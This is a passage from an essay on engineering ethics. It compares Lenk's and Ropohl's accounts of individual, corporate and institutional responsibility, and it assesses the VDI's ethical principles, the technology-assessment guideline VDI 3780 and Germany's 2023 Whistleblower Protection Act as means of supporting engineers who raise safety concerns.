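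Other rules concern the relation between a person and an organisation. Universal moral responsibility usually comes before role responsibility. Universal and direct moral responsibility also come before corporate responsibility, which Lenk calls secondary. The public good comes before particular non-moral interests. Another rule, which Lenk takes from the German technical standard DIN 31000, puts safety requirements before economic considerations in case of doubt.

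The Challenger disaster shows how the rules would work. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the maker of the space shuttle's booster rockets, had long considered the rubber sealing rings a weak point, especially in the cold. On the evening before the launch of 28 January 1986, Allen McDonald and Roger Boisjoly advised against it because of the cold forecast. NASA pressed for a launch. Robert Lund, an engineer in Thiokol's management, at first shared the objections. His superior, Jerry Mason, then told him to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Lund gave in, and all seven astronauts died.

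Lenk's rules give a clear answer in Lund's case. Mason had appealed to Lund's role as a manager, but under the rules that role does not outweigh the lives of the crew. The rules help Boisjoly much less, because he already had his priorities right but lacked the power to stop the launch. Ropohl's argument starts from this lack of power, since putting duties in the right order does not remove the limits on what an engineer can do.

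Another of Lenk's rules would worry a follower of Jonas. Lenk holds that direct moral responsibility is usually more important than responsibility for remote effects or very distant people, because nearby duties tend to be more urgent. He adds that this also depends on how severe and lasting the consequences are, and in a separate rule he gives the survival and quality of life of future generations "very high priority". But the rules do not settle what to do when a serious present need conflicts with a serious future danger. Under the last rule, the person in the situation should combine the different responsibilities in a humane way, which Lenk admits cannot be reduced to a formula.

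### Social traps and shared responsibility

Lenk also worked with Matthias Maring on harms that arise from many people's combined actions. In 1990 they published an article on responsibility and social traps, which are situations in which each person does what is best for himself and everyone ends up worse off. The standard example is the common pasture in Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay, which Lenk lists among his references. Lenk and Maring's 1995 essay, *Wer soll Verantwortung tragen?* (Who Should Bear Responsibility?), is about how to distribute responsibility in complex systems.

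Suppose 100 farmers share a pasture. An extra cow earns its owner 1 unit and does 10 units of damage to the grass, which all 100 farmers bear equally. The owner gains 1 and loses only 0.1, so he adds the cow. If all 100 do the same, each gains 1 and loses 10. Better information will not prevent this, because a farmer who understands the calculation perfectly still profits from adding a cow. Attending to the worse forecast, as Jonas recommends, does not change this incentive, but a charge of slightly more than 0.9 units per cow would make adding one unprofitable.

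This supports Ropohl's view that some problems need institutions, but it weakens his claim that an individual's share is marginal. In his traffic jam, one driver who stays at home changes practically nothing, whereas one farmer on the pasture who holds back saves the others 9.9 units of damage and gives up a gain of 0.9. The damage one farmer does is small compared with the total, but it is more than ten times what he gains. Whether an individual's restraint matters therefore depends on how the harm comes about, not only on the number of people involved.

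Lenk adopts the American philosopher John Ladd's view that moral responsibility is "non-exclusive". If one person is responsible for preventing a harm, others may be too, and no one's responsibility shrinks because others share it. Lenk contrasts this with the search for a scapegoat, in which finding one guilty person excuses everyone else. He thinks that courts and the public are too fond of this search and pay too little attention to preventing future harm.

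Ladd's idea does not settle who has to do what. Lenk speaks of graded co-responsibility and wants institutions to regulate and check it as far as possible, but neither he nor Ropohl says how to measure the grades.

### Can a corporation be morally responsible?

The American philosopher Peter French gave the boldest positive answer, that a corporation is a moral person with intentions of its own. He argued that its internal decision structure, a chain of authority and rules that determine what counts as its policy, allows it to adopt a decision that none of its members would have made alone. Critics reply that a corporation has no conscience and feels no guilt, and that the people who run it will welcome the chance to blame the company instead of themselves.

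Lenk takes a position between the two. He calls the question open but believes that companies and other institutions have moral responsibility. He rejects French's further claim that they are moral persons just as they are legal persons. The weak point of his view is that he does not explain how something can bear moral responsibility without being a moral person. The word "secondary" in his priority rules may offer an explanation. A firm's duties would then depend on the people who founded it and act for it, and would add to those people's personal duties without replacing them.

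In the 2009 chapter, Ropohl cites a book by Maring on corporate responsibility but does not discuss whether a corporation is a moral person. He reproaches industrial companies with being "unwilling" to take responsibility for technology, which makes sense only if they are able to take it. His systems theory supports the view that they are. But if firms, like engineers, need autonomy to be morally responsible, he would have to show that they have enough of it, even though he describes them as driven by the market.

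The Challenger case gives a good reason for holding organisations responsible in addition to their members. According to Lenk, NASA's project manager reported Thiokol's approval to his superiors without mentioning the engineers' objections. One can blame the manager for his silence and Lund for giving in, but an organisation in which a warning can fail to reach the next level has a defect that will remain after both men have left. Only the organisation can repair that defect, which is a practical reason for making demands on it, whether or not one considers it a person. This does not show that the organisation deserves blame in the way a person does.

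### Codes and the bodies behind them

Lenk's main thesis is that assigning responsibility to an individual usually no longer solves the problem of responsibility for large projects, and that purely political or legal solutions are not enough either. Ropohl's position agrees with this. Both also reject the belief that a code of ethics will make engineers behave ethically. Lenk wants codes to be part of a procedure that includes arbitration and a committee that can examine cases, and Ropohl writes that professional rules have no practical effect without such measures.

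Lenk called early for ombudsmen and ethics committees. In his talk at a conference in Bitburg, Lenk (1981) could still name only one German book from the previous decade titled "Technology and Responsibility". In 2009 he recalled that he had used that talk's conference to propose trusted persons for ethical questions in technology firms and an ombudsman for future generations. Such an ombudsman would give future generations the representative they lack in Ropohl's political discussion.

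The two also belonged to a group of philosophers that initiated a survey on ethical violations in engineering, which Ropohl ran. The newspaper *VDI-Nachrichten* asked its readers for cases and promised anonymity, but only nine came in. One was from an electronics specialist who doubted the safety instruments of the nuclear reactor at Kalkar. When his firm dismissed his concerns, he went to the public and to the technical inspection association. The firm fired him without notice and later sued him. It lost the case, and the court confirmed that he was free to call the reactor dangerous. As far as Lenk could tell, nothing at the plant changed as a result.

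Ropohl and Lenk differ in how much they expect of the individual in the meantime. Lenk insists that nobody else can make an engineer's moral decisions, and he praises three engineers who warned about the automatic train control of BART, the rapid transit system around San Francisco. They went to their superiors and then to the board, and lost their jobs after a board member informed the press. Ropohl would not deny that they acted well, but he gives more weight to the fact that most people in their position would keep quiet. Lenk shares this worry, since he doubts that moral responsibility can spread in working life if it requires martyrs.

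Lenk's own examples suggest that a committee helps, but not reliably. When a firm ignored an electrical engineer's warnings about a new prosthesis, the ethics body of the IEEE, the American association of electrical engineers, intervened and got the design changed. The ethics committee of another American engineers' association spent much of its time on advertising and unfair competition. The IEEE also supported the BART engineers in court, but they had to accept a poor settlement because they needed the money. Six years later, the IEEE gave each of them a certificate and 750 dollars.

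## The institutions Ropohl asked for and what became of them

The BART engineers received recognition only long after they had lost their jobs. Ropohl wanted institutions that would help engineers before they lost their jobs. He based this on the principle of subsidiarity, which comes from Catholic social teaching, and cited Pope Pius XI's encyclical *Quadragesimo anno* (1931). As Ropohl applied it, the principle requires the higher levels of society, namely firms, associations and politics, to support people who cannot cope with tasks that serve the common good.

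Politicians usually invoke subsidiarity for the opposite purpose, to stop a higher level from taking over what a lower one can do by itself. A national government, for example, should let a town run its own library. Both uses apply to engineers. An engineer who can make a machine quieter should not wait for a noise regulation, but when no single engineer can solve the problem, a firm, an association or the state has to. Subsidiarity therefore partly settles who must act first when an engineer, a firm and a legislature are each waiting for the others, but not who decides that a task is too much for one of them.

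The firm is the level directly above the engineer, but in the conflicts Ropohl describes, the firm has usually ignored the warning. Help then has to come from outside the firm, so he directs most of his proposals at universities, the engineers' association and lawmakers.

### Ropohl's proposals

| Limit on the engineer | What Ropohl proposed | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and values | a fifth to a third of engineering training for social and ethical questions; courses for working engineers | universities, employers |
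| Employment law | an ethics commission or ombudsman; support funds; awards; protection from dismissal | engineers' association, legislature |
| Market order | tying industry to democratically legitimate values | legislature, with public support |
| Power to act | technology assessment with those affected; more responsibility for higher levels | firms, associations, the state |

The share Ropohl proposed for social and ethical questions would take between seven months and a year of a three-year degree. Students would learn how technology and society affect each other, and would practise discussing technology's consequences with other specialists and the public. He thought Germany's switch to bachelor's and master's degrees had merely preserved the old specialisation. He does not say which technical subjects should get less time, which matters because he also holds engineers morally responsible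 for doing justified work competently.

An ethics commission or ombudsman would help engineers before they openly confronted their employer. According to Ropohl, the engineer in the Kongresshalle case later wished he had had such a body to turn to. A fund would support people whose commitment had caused them financial difficulty. If all quiet attempts failed, engineers could refuse the work or alert the public, and Ropohl demands unconditional protection from dismissal for both. He probably means that protection should not depend on whether the employer has another job to offer, as it does for people who refuse work on grounds of conscience. Taken literally, his demand would also protect someone who knowingly made a false accusation.

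These measures would make it safer for engineers to warn of problems, but would not give them the power to stop a project or change how millions of people use a product. Ropohl wants higher levels of society to decide such matters.

### The guideline VDI 3780

Technology assessment is supposed to prepare such decisions. The VDI's guideline on it, VDI 3780, first appeared in March 1991, and the bilingual edition, *Technikbewertung*, followed in 2000. Assessors who follow the guideline analyse a technology and its alternatives, estimate the consequences and judge them against stated values. They then work out options for suitable institutions to choose from.

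The guideline lists eight values: functionality, economy, prosperity, safety, health, environmental quality, personality development and the quality of society. *Anforderungen an Technologien*, teaching material from the Projektlabor der TU Berlin, reproduces some of the finer distinctions. "Economy" covers the costs, profits and growth of a single firm, while "prosperity" covers the whole economy, including full employment and fair distribution. A new production line can therefore do well on economy and badly on prosperity if it puts many people out of work. The guideline thus treats the firm's interest as only one consideration among several, which Ropohl finds lacking in the market order.

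Safety on this list ranges from the physical safety of one person to the survival of humanity, so it covers Jonas's main concern. Safety also includes the risk of misuse. Ropohl does not hold the makers of a general-purpose product responsible for its misuse, but a technology assessment can still examine that risk because its task is to find out what may happen rather than whom to blame.

Ropohl contributed to VDI 3780, but a committee issued it, so one cannot simply credit him with particular passages. *Technik und Ethik*, his collection with Lenk, contains a section with the same title as the guideline's chapter on values. Lehrerfortbildung BW, a teacher-training service in Baden-Württemberg, refers teachers to that section in its material on the "value octagon", a common name for the guideline's list of values.

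The 2000 edition of the guideline, VDI's *Technology assessment* in English, is still current, according to a catalogue entry. The entry also refers to VDI 7000, a 2015 guideline on early public participation in industrial and infrastructure projects. Together, the two guidelines cover much of what Ropohl wanted from assessment that involves the people affected. But VDI guidelines are recommendations, and a firm can ignore them unless a law or contract makes them binding.

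### Joining engineering ethics to technology assessment

At the end of his chapter, Ropohl calls for a synthesis of engineers' morality and assessments by politicians and their advisers, and advises against relying on either alone. He says this synthesis existed only in theory. In *Ethik und Technikbewertung* he distinguishes "reactive" assessment, which examines an existing technology, from "innovative" assessment, which takes place while a technology is being developed. Innovative assessment needs engineers because they are the first to know what is coming.

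Suppose engineers suspect that a new device emits harmful radiation. They report this while the design is still easy to change. Medical specialists investigate, and future users and neighbours discuss with them how much risk would be acceptable. A legislature then sets a limit, and the engineers adapt the design. The engineers need no medical training and do not impose their own values on anyone. Their firm does not lose customers to a less careful competitor, since the limit applies to all manufacturers.

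The procedure breaks down at the start if the employer forbids the engineers to pass on their suspicion. Ropohl's synthesis therefore depends on his reform of employment law. It also requires a body that will take up the suspicion. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, has had its own office for technology assessment since 1990, but members of parliament choose its topics, so an engineer cannot simply bring it a case.

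### Hubig on institutions and options

Under subsidiarity, institutions seem to be a backup for when individuals cannot cope. The philosopher Christoph Hubig, whose *Die Kunst des Möglichen II* (The Art of the Possible, 2007) is among Ropohl's references, argues instead that institutions shape what individuals can do before anyone makes a choice. Laws, markets and technical standards determine which means are available, what they cost and which goals are worth pursuing. Individuals are responsible for what they choose from these options, while institutional responsibility concerns the range of options.

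It makes little sense to blame a commuter for driving if nobody has built a railway. Similarly, Ropohl's engineer has to either risk his career or act against his conscience, and an ombudsman would give him a third option. From Hubig's perspective, somebody should answer for the lack of an ombudsman.

Ropohl's concept of institutional responsibility is close to this, but Hubig's starting point changes what institutions owe to engineers. If confidentiality rules create the engineer's dilemma, the lawmakers who wrote those rules are correcting a problem they caused when they change them, not just helping someone with a burden of his own. Hubig explains this case better. Ropohl's idea of support fits the limits on knowledge better, because no institution is to blame if one person cannot master engineering, medicine and law.

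Hubig also argues that people should keep options open for those who decide later. In its ethical principles of 2002, the VDI adopted a similar rule that engineers should preserve the conditions for responsible action and avoid consequences that become practical constraints, such as the pressure to recover an investment. For instance, a city that builds an oversized waste incinerator may spend decades looking for waste to burn. Unlike Ropohl's appeal to society's values, this rule gives future generations some protection even if the present majority does not care about them.

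### What the VDI promised

The VDI published the principles in March 2002 as *Ethische Grundsätze des Ingenieurberufs* (Ethical Principles of the Engineering Profession). In the foreword, VDI president Hubertus Christ recalled that the association had last emphasised engineers' special responsibility in 1950, in an "Engineer's Creed". Philosophers within the VDI had drafted the new text with specialists from other fields.

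Much of it agrees with Ropohl. Engineers are responsible for the consequences of their work, and they share that responsibility where they divide the work. They should take account of the eight values from VDI 3780, and if values conflict, sufficient safety comes before functionality and economy. Engineers who cannot settle a moral conflict with their employer should look for institutional support and, if necessary, alert the public or refuse to continue. To keep conflicts from going that far, they should support the creation of suitable bodies, especially within the VDI. The VDI promised in the preamble to take measures to advise and protect those involved.

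The principles alone could not protect anyone because, as the VDI states in the same document, employment law takes precedence over a professional code. Ropohl liked their clear language but, like Lenk, expected little from a code without an organization to support it. In his 2009 chapter he complained that the VDI had still done nothing to keep its promise by 2008. He added that its current slogan was "Sachen machen" (making things) and not "taking responsibility for technology", as if it wanted innovation regardless of the consequences.

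The current version of the VDI's *Ethische Grundsätze des Ingenieurberufs*, from September 2021, makes a weaker promise. The VDI now "promotes" measures for advice and protection instead of taking them. The document no longer calls for bodies within the association. It says instead that an office for initial advice "could" prevent conflicts from escalating, although this service already exists. It still lists going public and refusing to work as last resorts. Neither version mentions a support fund.

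The VDI has meanwhile expanded what it expects of individuals. The 2021 version makes engineers responsible towards future generations and the environment, and a clause on autonomous systems gives them shared responsibility for effects on the overall system their part belongs to. Ropohl would have questioned whether a single engineer can control those effects.

The association still meets some of his demands in part. In 2021 it committed itself to establishing a dialogue between science, business, politics and society about the design and use of technology. The VDI also offers members help with legal questions at work, according to a membership flyer. This may help an engineer who faces dismissal, but a legal adviser acts for the member and is not a neutral body that can investigate a dangerous product. As for training, engineers are asked in both versions of the principles to promote ethical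 reflection at universities. But the VDI cannot rewrite the curriculum, and a page of values in a project course is far less than a fifth of a degree.

### The whistleblower law of 2023

The state has done more than the VDI. Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Gesetz für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen*, 2023) implements a 2019 EU directive and came into force on 2 July 2023. Kölbel (2025) explains in *Die Institutionalisierung externen Whistleblowings in Deutschland durch die externe Meldestelle des Bundes* that organisations above a certain size must set up an internal reporting office, and that the federal government runs an external one at its Federal Office of Justice. Employees can go to either office first. Employers may not dismiss or otherwise punish people for a report that the act covers.

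The external office comes closest to the neutral body Ropohl wanted. Its staff advise people who are still deciding whether to report. They keep these people's identities confidential, and can contact the firm or pass the case to an authority. But they do not mediate between engineers and employers over what is morally acceptable.

The act only partly meets Ropohl's demand for protection from dismissal. Employees who go public are protected only in certain cases, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or there is an immediate danger to the public. It does not protect employees who refuse to work. Kölbel points out that it also does not apply to people who go directly to the police or a supervisory authority, such as a building inspectorate. They have to rely on older case law, which usually protects them only if they first tried to solve the problem internally and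 failed.

The act is also limited to breaches of law. According to the external office's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2024* (Externe Meldestelle des Bundes, 2025), people can report crimes, certain offences against worker protection, and breaches of particular EU rules. The act does not protect an engineer who thinks a legal product will do great harm, though Ropohl expects engineers to foresee such harm. A building that met every standard of its time but later became dangerous could also be a difficult case. Campaigners want lawmakers to close this gap. Whistleblower-Netzwerk's *Novellierung des Hinweisgeberschutzgesetzes* (2025) asks them to include other serious misconduct, and Transparency International Deutschland's *Hinweisgeberschutz weiter verbessern* (2024) asks them to include any misconduct that the public has an interest in knowing about. Both demands were still in the parliament's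 lobby register in the summer of 2026.

The external office received 410 reports in the second half of 2023, 1,802 in 2024 and more than 1,400 in the first half of 2025. Deutscher Bundestag's *Externe Meldestelle legt Jahresbericht für 2025 vor* (2026) reports another marked rise for 2025 as a whole. In July 2024 the office introduced a channel that lets staff ask anonymous informants questions, and over 90 per cent of reports now come through it. The office also received 814 requests for advice in 2024.

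Fewer reports lead to further action. In 2024 the office passed 71 cases to public prosecutors and 143 to other authorities, and 23 led to internal investigations. That makes at most 237 cases, equal to about 13 per cent of the number of reports that year. The office learned of 33 criminal investigations and no court proceedings. Some reports fall outside the act, and staff often cannot pass on a report if an anonymous informant stops answering. But the office also describes cases in which environmental, fire safety and other authorities inspected a site and ended violations. It does not count engineers separately, so these figures cannot show whether the act has helped them.

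The rising numbers do not mean that most people who know of wrongdoing now speak up. In the international research that Kölbel reviews, at most a low double-digit percentage of insiders take their knowledge outside the organisation. Insiders stay silent mainly because they fear punishment, but most people prefer internal channels even when outside bodies offer anonymity, protection and rewards. This supports Ropohl's expectation that most engineers will keep quiet, and it suggests that legal protection alone will not change that. The government is evaluating the act. *Sie sind gefragt* (Statistisches Bundesamt, 2025) invites firms with internal reporting offices to take part in a survey, but their answers are unlikely to show how many employees said nothing.

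### Who would create the institutions?

Ropohl concludes that individuals are overburdened, industrial firms unwilling, and law and politics undecided. Yet firms and politicians would have to create many of the institutions he asks for. A board that does not want to hear about a dangerous roof has little reason to pay for an ombudsman who will ask about it. Ropohl criticises appeals to engineers because they require people to act against strong pressure, but his own proposals seem to require the same of boards and governments.

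The VDI's record supports this objection. It could have appointed an ombudsman without a new law or the consent of any firm, and its members would have benefited. It had promised to help them, but nineteen years later an advice office was still only a possibility in its principles.

The whistleblower law is a better outcome for Ropohl. He expected a thorough reform of employment law only once the public had become more critical of producers' freedom to make what they like. But the EU obliged Germany to act, and Germany passed the law about a year and a half after the deadline. An undecided government can therefore act if a higher level of government presses it to, which fits the idea of subsidiarity better than Ropohl's pessimism does.

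The purpose of the law also helps to explain its limits. Kölbel distinguishes three reasons for protecting people who report to outsiders: their individual freedom, democratic control of the powerful, and better enforcement of the law within organisations. German lawmakers openly pursued the third. A state that wants to learn about offences has good reason to protect the people who report them, but less reason to protect an engineer with a moral objection to a lawful product. Kölbel also notes that internal reporting offices serve the public only if firms deal with the reports in the public interest, and researchers disagree about whether they do. In the surveys he cites, only about a third of those who reported internally were satisfied with the organisation's response.

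Ropohl's best answer to the objection would be that individuals can help build institutions, which takes less courage than fighting an employer alone. An engineer who proposes at a VDI meeting that the association appoint an ombudsman risks much less than one who accuses his own firm in a newspaper, and he can look for allies first. The VDI's principles of 2002 asked engineers to support the creation of such institutions, but the association dropped that sentence in 2021.
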